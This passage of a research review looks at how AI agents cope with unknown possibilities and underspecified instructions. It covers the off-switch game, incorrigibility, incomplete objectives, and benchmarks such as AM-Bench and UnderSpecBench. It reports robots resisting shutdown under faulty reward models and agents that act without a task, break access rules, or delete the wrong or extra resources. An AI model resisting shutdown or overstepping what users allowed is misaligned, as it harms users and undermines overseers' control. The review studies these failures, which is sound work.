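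This advantage depends on the robot knowing all the features that matter. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with an accurate model, but it still eventually got the full benefit of acting on its own judgment. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

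Some errors in a robot's model of a person are harmless. A robot that chooses the weights under which the person's orders are most likely takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how often the person errs, because overestimating the person's mistakes rescales all the weights together and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. But *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, a model of people as noisily rational can be wrong only about the amount of noise, and a model that assumes perfectly optimal behavior can be wrong about essentially nothing.

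An agent that does not consider the right interpretation may also resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) argued that a robot unsure of what a person wants has a reason to accept shutdown, because the person's attempt to stop it is evidence that it is about to do harm. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objected that this argument works only if the robot's hypotheses include one under which shutting down is best.

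The objection rests on a small game in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the person knows which is right. In 10% of cases, a programmer has put a wrong sign in the robot's reward function, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action regardless of its orders. If the person then tells it to shut down, which is worth 0, the order may change its belief about which value is right, but it prefers to continue under either one.

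In 5% of games, the robot has the faulty function and the risky action is worth −50. These games lower the average result by 2.5, and no game can yield more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever orders they give. Programming the robot to obey shutdown orders unconditionally raises the average to 0.9, but the improvement disappears if the robot can avoid the states in which those orders work.

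Carey designed these games to make the robot fail, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. But they do show that uncertainty about values makes a robot cautious only about the possibilities it represents. Carey's preferred remedy is a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system. *Human Control* (2023) later set out four conditions under which a robot of this kind accepts shutdown, including that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the robot knows everything the person has observed.

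### What happens to the things an objective omits

An agent's mistaken beliefs do no damage if it never acts on them, and it may do some good if it acts on them only a little. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when an agent pursues an incomplete objective indefinitely. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the agent cannot keep increasing all the attributes forever.

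Their example is a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and the other two attributes at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the agent shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can drop below zero, the agent stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The agent's own score rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1, so the score doesn't show when the agent began to do harm.

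In this example, the floor at zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can exceed any given amount under two conditions. First, for any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result then holds whichever attributes the designer mentions and however the agent searches. If the first condition fails, an agent can pursue at least some incomplete objectives without this guaranteed loss.

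Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. The more there is of an attribute, the less the person gains from spending another unit of resources on it. The condition holds if this gain shrinks toward zero for every attribute, the attributes contribute separately to both value and resource use, and increasing an attribute always takes a non-negligible amount of resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The agent could leave unchanged every attribute its objective omits, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. An agent cannot easily protect something it doesn't know exists, but it could try to change as little as possible overall. Alternatively, the person could replace the objective at regular intervals with one that mentions whatever they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes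 the world slowly enough for the person to react. It also requires the person to notice what is getting worse.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a designer would have to specify to make a fixed objective safe when the objective scores outcomes rather than actions and the agent pursuing it knows its environment well. Describing one safe outcome isn't enough, because it may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer must in effect list many alternatives. The paper estimates that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

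The estimate depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If 1% of outcomes are safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, the simplest version of the model gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The requirement becomes impractical only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer. The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas people's preferences follow patterns. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that the conclusion still holds, but they leave more realistic extensions to future work. They also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent with limited capabilities can produce better results than having no agent, even if its objective is very incomplete.

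### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted theories without thinking of alternatives that fit the evidence just as well and that later scientists adopted. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, accepted Newton's mechanics without comparing it with relativity, which nobody had thought of yet. Stanford concludes that some of today's fundamental theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of. The main objection is that the past may be a poor guide, since far more scientists now search for alternatives, with better methods.

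One response, which Abner Shimony proposed in 1970, is to set aside some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. The usual objection is that updating requires a likelihood, and nobody can say how probable an observation would be under an unstated theory.

This objection matters less when the agent already knows what kind of hypothesis it is missing, as it does with the coin. Suppose the catch-all is that the coin has some other bias, with every probability of heads between 0 and 100% equally likely, and that it has the same prior as the fair coin. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the two are still about equally probable. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the catch-all is about 20 million times as probable as the fair coin. With an unfamiliar request from a user, the agent would have much less idea of what to expect if one of the other readings were right.

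Another question is what an agent should believe once it does think of something new. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they called reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state a general version. If A and B are incompatible basic propositions that the agent already considered possible, their relative probability should stay the same:

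P_before(A) / P_before(B) = P_after(A) / P_after(B)

Suppose you think a cinema's film tonight is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and that it must be a thriller or a comedy. You then realize that it could also be a drama (an expansion of the possibilities), or that its language could be easy or difficult (a refinement, which divides the possibilities you already had). Under the rule, you should still consider German twice as likely as French in either case, which seems reasonable.

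Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. If the agent with the coin thinks of 60% after 100 tosses, the rule preserves the odds of 4,700 to one for 50% over 80% but does not set the odds between 60% and either of them. The agent can work these out if it kept a record of the tosses, which favor 60% over 50% by about 7.5 to one. If it stored only its probabilities, it would have to collect new evidence.

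Steele and Stefánsson object that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new idea can change what the old evidence means. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "the old branch" minutes after `search-old` fails a test. The agent thinks `search-old` is four times as likely to be the target as `payments-2023`, because the failed test is its only explanation for the request's timing. The agent then realizes that a warning about storage space might have prompted the request. This second explanation doesn't involve `search-old`, so the ratio should probably fall, but the rule would keep it at four.

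According to Steele and Stefánsson, becoming aware of something replaces the whole set of possibilities and can change how the old propositions relate to one another. On their view, no clear line separates the beliefs a discovery affects from those it doesn't. The view's main difficulty is that it gives an agent no general rule to follow. Some defenders of standard Bayesianism also reject its starting point, arguing that a discovery only divides possibilities the agent already had, so ordinary updating is enough.

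Other proposals try to preserve part of the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) propose a version in which a discovery can also rule out states that the agent had considered possible. Schipper (2025) lets an agent that slightly doubts its prior abandon that prior when it becomes aware of something new. Roussos (2024) argues in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that an agent must settle how its set of possibilities has changed before it assigns probabilities.

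All of these rules apply after the agent has thought of a new possibility. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) points out that the original version of reverse Bayesianism also left out beliefs about becoming aware of new possibilities, which Karni and Vierø added in 2017. Such beliefs could help an agent even if it cannot say what it might discover. If users have revealed readings that it missed in three of its last 20 similar tasks, it has some reason to expect that it will miss another.

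### Which gaps an agent can detect

The agent with the coin can detect its problem without thinking of a new hypothesis, by checking its results against what the hypothesis it favors predicts. A fair coin should give about 50 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of 5. It will miss 50 by 10 or more about 6% of the time, so 60 heads is only mildly suspicious. But 600 heads in 1,000 tosses is more than six standard deviations above the expected 500. The agent can't see this from its probabilities, because they only compare the two hypotheses with each other.

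Milli and colleagues built a similar check into their robot. When the robot estimates a person's preferences from a single order, the best action under that estimate should almost always be the one ordered, since some set of weights on the features can usually justify it. The robot obeys its first ten orders and makes a separate estimate from each. If the best action often differs from the order, the robot is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and no worse when none were.

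Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tested their method on a robot arm guided by people. Their model uses a number, β, for how closely a person's movements follow a given preference. A β of zero means the person moves at random. Most methods fix β in advance, but their robot estimates it together with the preference. If β is low under every preference the robot considers, it treats that set of preferences as incomplete.

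In one test, 12 people showed a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee to a table. The robot's model included distance from the table, distance from a laptop and efficiency of movement. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right preference with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a distance the model did not include, the robot had low confidence in every preference it could represent.

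In a second study, another 12 people physically corrected the arm while it moved. When a correction concerned something in the robot's model, estimating β did not significantly change how well the robot learned. When the correction concerned something the model lacked, a robot with a fixed β could mistake a push meant to straighten the cup for a preference about its distance from the table. Estimating β significantly reduced such mistakes by making the robot learn less from the correction, so it still did not learn to keep the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could instead stop and ask when its confidence is low.

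A robot cannot tell from low confidence alone what is missing, or even whether its hypothesis space is at fault. It may have considered the right preference but have a poor model of how people move. For example, under the robot's formula, the best way to keep a cup close to the table was to lower it immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. After one such demonstration, the robot was unsure of the preference even though its hypothesis space included it. All 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify it.

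A missing preference can also go unnoticed if it leads to the same behavior as one the robot knows. When people started from a different position, some of the movements that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop. From one such movement, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. More varied demonstrations would help, but Bobu and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as the hypothesis space grows, since a larger space is more likely to contain a wrong hypothesis that fits the behavior. The advice to give robots extra features therefore involves a tradeoff, because a larger space is less likely to omit the right preference but makes any omission harder to detect.

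An agent can therefore detect a gap on its own when the gap produces observations that the agent records and that all its hypotheses make improbable. Many gaps produce no such observations. The recommendation service could reduce its users' well-being without producing a surprising measurement if nobody measures well-being. Or suppose a coin alternates strictly between heads and tails, and an agent considers only hypotheses about how biased the coin is. A fair coin makes every sequence of 100 tosses equally probable, so the agent would find this sequence no more surprising than any other. It would count 50 heads and become more confident that the coin was fair.

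Carey gives an example in which an agent's own checks would wrongly confirm its model. A person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the agent's model treats the two as the same action. The agent always correctly predicts that the person will take "the action", so it passes any test based on how well it predicts the person. When it takes over, it performs the worse action every time but records it as the same action the person took.

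## Do language models notice that a request has several readings?

A language model could often find the competing readings of an ambiguous request by examining the request itself, although some other gaps can't be detected from anything an agent observes. Researchers can test whether a model notices ambiguity by asking it whether a request is ambiguous, or by giving it the request and watching what it does, and the two methods produce quite different results.

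### Judging a question and answering it

Much of this research uses AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset built from real search queries. Its creators found that more than half of the queries had several plausible answers, and they rewrote each of those queries as a set of specific questions. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version. AmbiEnt, a 2023 dataset, covers sentences whose wording or grammar makes it unclear what follows from them.

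Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous, and had ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family both answer and judge them. GPT-5 nano then checked each response to the answering task for an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Five of the models did as follows:

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called clear | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
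|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 0.5% |

Eight of the ten models recognized roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous questions. Yet seven of the ten answered more than 95% of them, and none asked for clarification on more than 5%. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing". Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones.

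The evidence that models "know" when a question is ambiguous is weaker than it looks. The average of each model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on clear ones is between 51% and 62%, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o called about 65% of the specific rewrites ambiguous. Some of these judgments may be right, since the labelers could have missed a reading, but most of the models were clearly inclined to answer "ambiguous" when someone raised the possibility.

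The evidence that models don't show they have noticed several readings has problems too. Su and Cardie asked the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged clarifying questions. Their categories also don't separate answers that cover several readings from answers that pick one without saying so. GPT-5 nano's labels are slightly inconsistent as well. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer and 0.3% as containing a clarifying question, but classed only 91.7% as answers with no question or refusal. These problems don't change the finding that the models almost never asked for clarification.

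The models asked even fewer clarifying questions when given relevant documents. With Wikipedia passages added to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of clarifying questions on ambiguous queries fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. GPT-4o got better at recognizing clear questions (from 38% to 64%) but worse at recognizing ambiguous ones (from 80% to 62%). Su and Cardie suggest that models treat relevant text as a sign that a question is answerable, instead of checking the text for a second answer. Agents that search before answering could be especially prone to this.

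Models also noticed some kinds of ambiguity more than others. When they explained why a question was ambiguous, they mentioned people or things that share a name more often than human annotators did, and scope much less often. The question "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope because it could call for a list of continents or the site of a single battle.

### Newer models

Most of these models were old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the others in the table are older. But the paper is inconsistent about the Claude models: the main text names Claude 3.5, while one appendix lists Claude 4.5.

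Newer models can find ambiguities when told to look for them. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) gave four models business tasks with three planted ambiguities each and required the models to name exactly three types. The types they named were correct 83% of the time for DeepSeek 3.2, 88% for GPT-5.1, 92% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every task was ambiguous, so the test could not show whether these models also wrongly report ambiguity in clear requests.

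In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on search questions. They wrote 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, and planted 463 ambiguities and factual errors in them. At each step an agent could search, answer or ask a simulated user. They compared a neutral prompt, which did not mention ambiguity, with a guided prompt that warned the agent about it. The main measure was an F1 score, which is high only if an agent asks at most of the ambiguous steps and seldom asks at the others.

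Averaged over ten models, the score rose from 45% with the neutral prompt to 65% with the warning. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 49% to 69%, and Qwen3.6-Max from 16% to 52%. The models probably did more than ask questions indiscriminately, because all ten also became more accurate overall at deciding when to ask. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen3.6-Max had asked only about one question per 14 tasks, but about 95% of its questions were good, so it could evidently write useful ones.

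This test counts a model as detecting an ambiguity only if the model asks about it, so it can't distinguish a model that noticed and said nothing from one that never noticed. Tao and colleagues suggest that agents that searched repeatedly and then guessed may have noticed the ambiguity without asking. These agents got past 52% of ambiguous steps, compared with 57% for agents that guessed right away and 93% for those that searched and then asked. Tao and colleagues argue that repeated searching often means an agent has already found several candidates. It could also mean that the agent has found none that fits.

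*InteractComp* (2025) had earlier found that agents have a similar ability they don't use. The best of 17 models answered 13.7% of ambiguous search queries correctly, compared with 71.5% when given the full context. Forcing agents to interact with the user brought large gains.

### Research agents given incomplete questions

Wen and colleagues studied what happens when an agent has to write a long report with citations and gets no hint. They began with the 176 initial questions to which the junior researchers had later added information. Scope, such as a time period or population, was missing from 45% of these questions, a precise technical term from 37%, and a preference about the answer from 33%. Scope was the most common gap, and it is also the kind of ambiguity that Su and Cardie's models tended to overlook.

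GPT-5.4 mini then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in questions from three research benchmarks, and two team members checked the results. Wen and colleagues also tested whether such questions were realistic by rewriting the researchers' final questions and pairing them with the researchers' own first attempts. GPT-4o identified the machine-written version only 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another.

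Three agents answered both the complete and the incomplete questions. Another model sorted their responses into Ask (the agent requested clarification), Assume (it stated an assumption and continued) and Unaware (it gave no sign of noticing a gap). These are the ranges across the three benchmarks when every applicable kind of detail was missing:

| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
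| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

"Unaware" is a stronger word than the measurement supports. An agent was counted as unaware if neither its report nor its recorded reasoning mentioned a problem, but it might have noticed a gap without writing about it. Some of the altered questions also look complete. One original question asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis, and the altered version omitted the severity. DR Tulu's answer still covered everything the original question required, so it is hard to say that the agent missed anything.

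In most cases, though, the reports became much less useful. Wen and colleagues scored each report by how well it covered what the complete question asked for. On the ResearchQA benchmark, DR Tulu's average fell from 0.79 to 0.29, GPT-5.4's from 0.61 to 0.22 and Tongyi's from 0.84 to 0.33. On the other two benchmarks, scores fell by between 26% and 53%. In one example, the complete question asked about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy, but the version given to DR Tulu didn't mention the operation. DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

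The citations were no worse when the questions were less specific. For DR Tulu, 50% of cited documents supported the claims attached to them with complete questions, and 51% did with the least specific ones. For GPT-5.4, the shares were 71% and 69%, which is not a significant difference. A reader who checks the sources would therefore find nothing unusual in a report that answers the wrong question.

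The agents' searches did change. A larger share of the words in their queries came from outside the user's question, earlier queries and the documents they had found. These words presumably came from the models' training, which suggests that the agents were filling the gaps with whatever was most familiar. The agents also jumped between aspects of a topic more often and spent less effort narrowing down any one aspect.

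### Why stated assumptions went with worse answers

Wen and colleagues found that, in three of four conditions, reports in which the agent noticed a gap and stated an assumption (Assume) lost more coverage than reports in which it noticed nothing (Unaware).

The agents chose when to state an assumption, so this doesn't show that stating one makes a report worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents tended to notice severe gaps and miss mild ones, which a plausible guess could fill. Suppose that stating an assumption adds 5 points to any report. If agents state one when the missing detail lowers the score by 40 points, but not when it lowers the score by 20, reports with assumptions will lose 35 points and the others 20. A fair test would have the same agent answer the same question with and without stating an assumption.

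The score also doesn't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. In one example, the altered question replaced the species name *Duddingtonia flagrans* with "a fungus" and asked about its trapping nets. DR Tulu wrote that it would interpret the nets in two ways, one of which led it to an unrelated group of fungi. Its coverage fell from 0.75 to 0.25, but a user who read the explanation would immediately see what had gone wrong.

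### Acting without a task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took 400 situations from partly completed runs in a simulated household, a science lab and an online shop, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions, what was in front of it and what it could do next. Its instructions were to write down its thinking and then either act or ask the user a question. Five models responded ten times to each situation.

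GPT-5.6-Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the test, acted in 81% of its responses in the household, 37% in the lab and 95% in the shop. Qwen3-32B acted in more than 90% of its responses in all three settings. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted at rates similar to GPT-5.6-Sol's.

Acting without a task is sometimes reasonable, because looking around is useful whatever the goal, and an agent that has just picked up a phone and walked to a safe has some evidence about what it was doing. GPT-5.6-Sol relied heavily on its recent actions as evidence. In the household, it acted in 99.7% of responses when those actions suggested a definite next step, but in only 28.9% when an object or destination was still unclear.

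This defense fails for many actions in the shop, where models noticed that information was missing and acted as if it were not. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the user's goal. It then noticed that it had selected grey curtains a moment earlier, treated its own click as evidence that the user wanted grey, and bought them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged the missing requirements in 920 of its 960 shop actions, and a judge model found that all 920 depended on details DeepSeek did not have.

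GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the problem in only 1–3% of its actions, but it may have noticed the missing task without mentioning it. The analysis it returned was typically about 100 characters long, compared with about 3,000 for DeepSeek.

### Signals inside the model

Measurements of a model's internal activity can help show whether it notices ambiguity, because they don't depend on what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues trained probes that could often detect ambiguity from a single neuron, and in each of the three models they tested, the same neuron was the most informative on two different datasets. But their clear questions contained details, such as a time or place, that their ambiguous ones lacked, so the probes may have partly detected those details instead of the ambiguity.

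Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used questions that differ in a more controlled way. Some, such as the cotangent of −540°, break a formal rule and so have no answer, while others are similar but answerable. For each of 11 open models, they calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds. They then scored new questions by how far the model's activity, before it had written a word, pointed in the direction of that difference. When an impossible question was compared with an answerable one, the impossible one scored higher about 94% of the time.

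The models still often gave an answer. One reason may be that the signal has little connection to the mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests. Both correspond to directions in the models' activity, and the cosine between them averaged only 0.087, where 1 would mean the directions were the same and 0 would mean they were perpendicular. Adding the signal to Mistral-7B's activity made the model more likely to object to answerable questions, and subtracting it made the model less likely to object to impossible ones. Both effects were at least 33 percentage points larger than those of random directions. Results for other models were less consistent, and the effect was weaker for questions whose answer was absent from a passage, which are closer to ordinary missing information.

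In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether such signals carry over between datasets. Probes trained to detect missing information in one set of math problems worked fairly well on other sets, ranking the incomplete problem higher than the complete one 77–97% of the time. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer worked poorly on math, although this difference shrank when the researchers controlled for wording. Models may not have a single internal signal for missing information.

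Kamiński and colleagues also used a probe to decide when a model should ask for more information in a conversation. This approach came within 0.08 of the success rate of a system told which turns lacked information, but it did not reliably beat ordinary generation. Kamiński and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mostly to how the models used the clarifications they received, not to failures to detect missing information.

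Models may represent vague words differently from ambiguous ones, which could help explain why they overlook missing scope. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) used invented words, some with several meanings and some with one general meaning. A synonym for one of the meanings changed the models' activity, but a more specific term for a general word did not. The models may leave a general word general, or the specific term may have been too similar to the general word for a difference to show.

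### Training or prompting

Su and Cardie suggest that models hide their doubts because human raters reward answers that look helpful. Their experiment covers only fully trained models, so it does not test this. For more direct evidence, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 questions in *AbstentionBench* that a model should not answer definitively, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight is unknown. They counted a response as abstaining if it asked for clarification, expressed uncertainty or declined to answer.

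Kirichenko and colleagues then compared how often Tülu 3 abstained after each stage of training, using versions its developers had released. Training on example responses, and then on data about which responses are preferred, generally made the model abstain more. But it abstained less on questions that lacked necessary context, with a sharp drop after training on the examples. The researchers think the examples may have included too few such questions. A final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention.

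Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did worse than the models they were built from, abstaining 24% less on average. Their reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but their final answers were definite and sometimes relied on invented details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap between what reasoning models register internally and what they output. Most of these models are now old, and the pattern may not hold for newer ones. Tao and colleagues found that more reasoning effort improved performance on their search questions.

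Training agents on recorded actions may add a further problem. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models this way, the models paid less attention to the task description and more to their current surroundings. They also became more likely to repeat a recorded action after the researchers changed the task. In one case, the model correctly restated that two phones belonged in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A model can often predict the recorded action from its surroundings alone, so it can learn to reproduce the action without using the task description.

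Training after the initial stage cannot be the whole explanation, however. Du and Hu found their signal for impossible questions in models that had only learned to predict text, and it was already almost perpendicular to the direction for harmful requests. In these cases, later training failed to connect the signal to a response, rather than teaching the models to ignore something they had previously acted on.

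The other explanation is that models recognize ambiguity only when a prompt makes them look for it. The improvement that Tao and colleagues saw after a warning fits this explanation, as does Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that models abstained more often when a system prompt described when to abstain. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) also fits, since it found that reasoning models often got stuck on one interpretation of a conversational question and sometimes missed interpretations of database queries entirely. In some cases a model may not know the other interpretations. Tang and colleagues report that larger models can give more of the valid answers to AmbigQA questions, but even the best model gave far fewer than exist.

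The internal signals are evidence against a strong version of the lack-of-prompting explanation, because they appear without any mention of ambiguity. Some agents also wrote that their task was missing and carried on, although they had explicit permission to ask. Training better explains their behavior. Lack of prompting is the better explanation when reasoning never gets past one interpretation, since a general signal that something is unclear does not identify the other reading.

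A warning could work by making a model search for other readings or by making it more likely to mention a doubt it already has. Measuring the same internal signal with and without the warning could help show which. If the model asked for clarification more often but the signal stayed the same, the warning probably made it more likely to mention its doubt.

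## What do agents do when instructions leave something out?

An agent that misreads an instruction may delete a branch or open private records before anyone checks, whereas a chatbot that misreads a question gives a poor answer and the user can ask again. In most experiments on such mistakes, researchers take a task with a known correct outcome, remove part of the instruction or make it vague, and leave the files, tools and scoring unchanged. If an agent then does worse than it did with the full instruction, the missing information is probably the cause.

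### Goals, context and constraints

Huang and colleagues released AM-Bench in October 2026. It has 48 practical tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting a directory's permissions, and seven versions of each task. One version has complete instructions, and each of the other six makes either the goal, the context (which files, records or tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent may access or change) ambiguous or missing. Two OpenAI models, two DeepSeek models and GLM-5.3 attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

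A run counts as completed if the agent produced the required result by the required steps, and as compliant if it broke none of the rules in the complete version. Success requires both. These are the averages over all 20 combinations of model and harness:

| Version of the task | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
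| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, but had little effect on compliance. Unclear constraints lowered compliance by 73.0 points and completion by only 2.1. Unclear context lowered completion by 51.3 points and required the most processing. When the context was ambiguous, agents used about 69% more text than with complete instructions, probably because they kept comparing candidate sources.

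An agent may break a constraint without the result showing it. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on a website's access logs 12 times across two harnesses. Six runs had complete instructions and six had ambiguous constraints. All 12 reports were identical, but the agent had broken an access rule in five of the runs, four of them with ambiguous constraints.

The drop of 73.0 points overstates how readily agents break rules. In a task about scheduling a meeting, the complete version prohibits opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool descriptions warn that both expose private material. The version with missing constraints removes the prohibition and the warnings, then tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful, so an agent that follows the instructions breaks a rule it was never shown. The ambiguous version is a fairer test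 because it still forbids clearly secret material but describes the same tools as part of the final submission. Agents complied in 46.6% of such runs and asked for clarification in 5.8%.

The drop in completion has a similar problem. In the line-counting task, for example, the version with a missing goal contains no request, so nobody could work out what the user wants. The sensible response is to ask, but nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so an agent that asked and waited was scored as not completing the task.

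Many agents that failed to finish hadn't asked for clarification, though. For GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 112 of the runs with missing goals ended unfinished but compliant, and the agent had asked in only 55 of them. Repeated runs also suggest that agents often guessed. With ambiguous goals, a given model and harness succeeded at a task in at least one of three attempts 39.7% of the time, but in all three only 10.8% of the time. With complete instructions, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%.

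### What answers to the agents' questions could have recovered

Since nobody replied to the agents, Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have achieved. They kept the result of every run without a request for clarification. For each run with one, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

Estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

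C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and F is the share of the three matching complete runs that succeeded.

Answering the agents' questions raises estimated success from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals are missing, and from zero to 3.2% when constraints are missing. Each gain is roughly the share of runs in which the agent asked, multiplied by the share of those runs that an answer would have rescued. This is 31.8% × 76%, or about 24 points, for missing goals and 4.9% × 65%, or about 3 points, for missing constraints. Answers would have helped most of the agents that asked, but agents seldom asked whether something was allowed, so clarification leaves most violations in place.

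The estimate assumes that the user supplies every missing detail, and it doesn't count any violation the agent committed before asking. Even with these generous assumptions, average compliance with unclear constraints rises only from about 26% to 30%.

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of incomplete tasks when it ran in the NullClaw harness and in 3.0% when it ran in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6-Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). Performance on complete tasks was a poor predictor of performance on incomplete ones. The two OpenAI models had the highest success rates on complete tasks and the lowest on incomplete ones.

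### Acting on the wrong object, or on too much

While AM-Bench checks whether an agent kept to the rules, UnderSpecBench (Ji and colleagues, July 2026) checks what the agent's actions changed. It has 69 operations tasks, such as deleting a stale branch, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task is worded 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of precision about the target, and two levels of possible damage. The agents worked in isolated copies of each environment and could run commands without asking for confirmation. A program then compared the environment before and after each run.

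The program checks for two kinds of overstepping. An agent acts on the wrong target if it changes something other than the intended object, for example by deleting `search-old` when the user meant `payments-2023`. It goes over scope if it does more than the task requires, even with the right target, such as by deleting `payments-2023` with a pattern that also matches other people's branches. A run can show both faults, and it counts as safe only if the agent did what the user intended and nothing else.

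Ji and colleagues report that agents overstepped in 55.8–67.8% of runs, but they describe the denominator inconsistently. The abstract gives it as all runs and the introduction as the runs in which the agent acted. Their detailed results settle the matter:

| Harness and model | Safe, all runs | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, runs with an action | Asked, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
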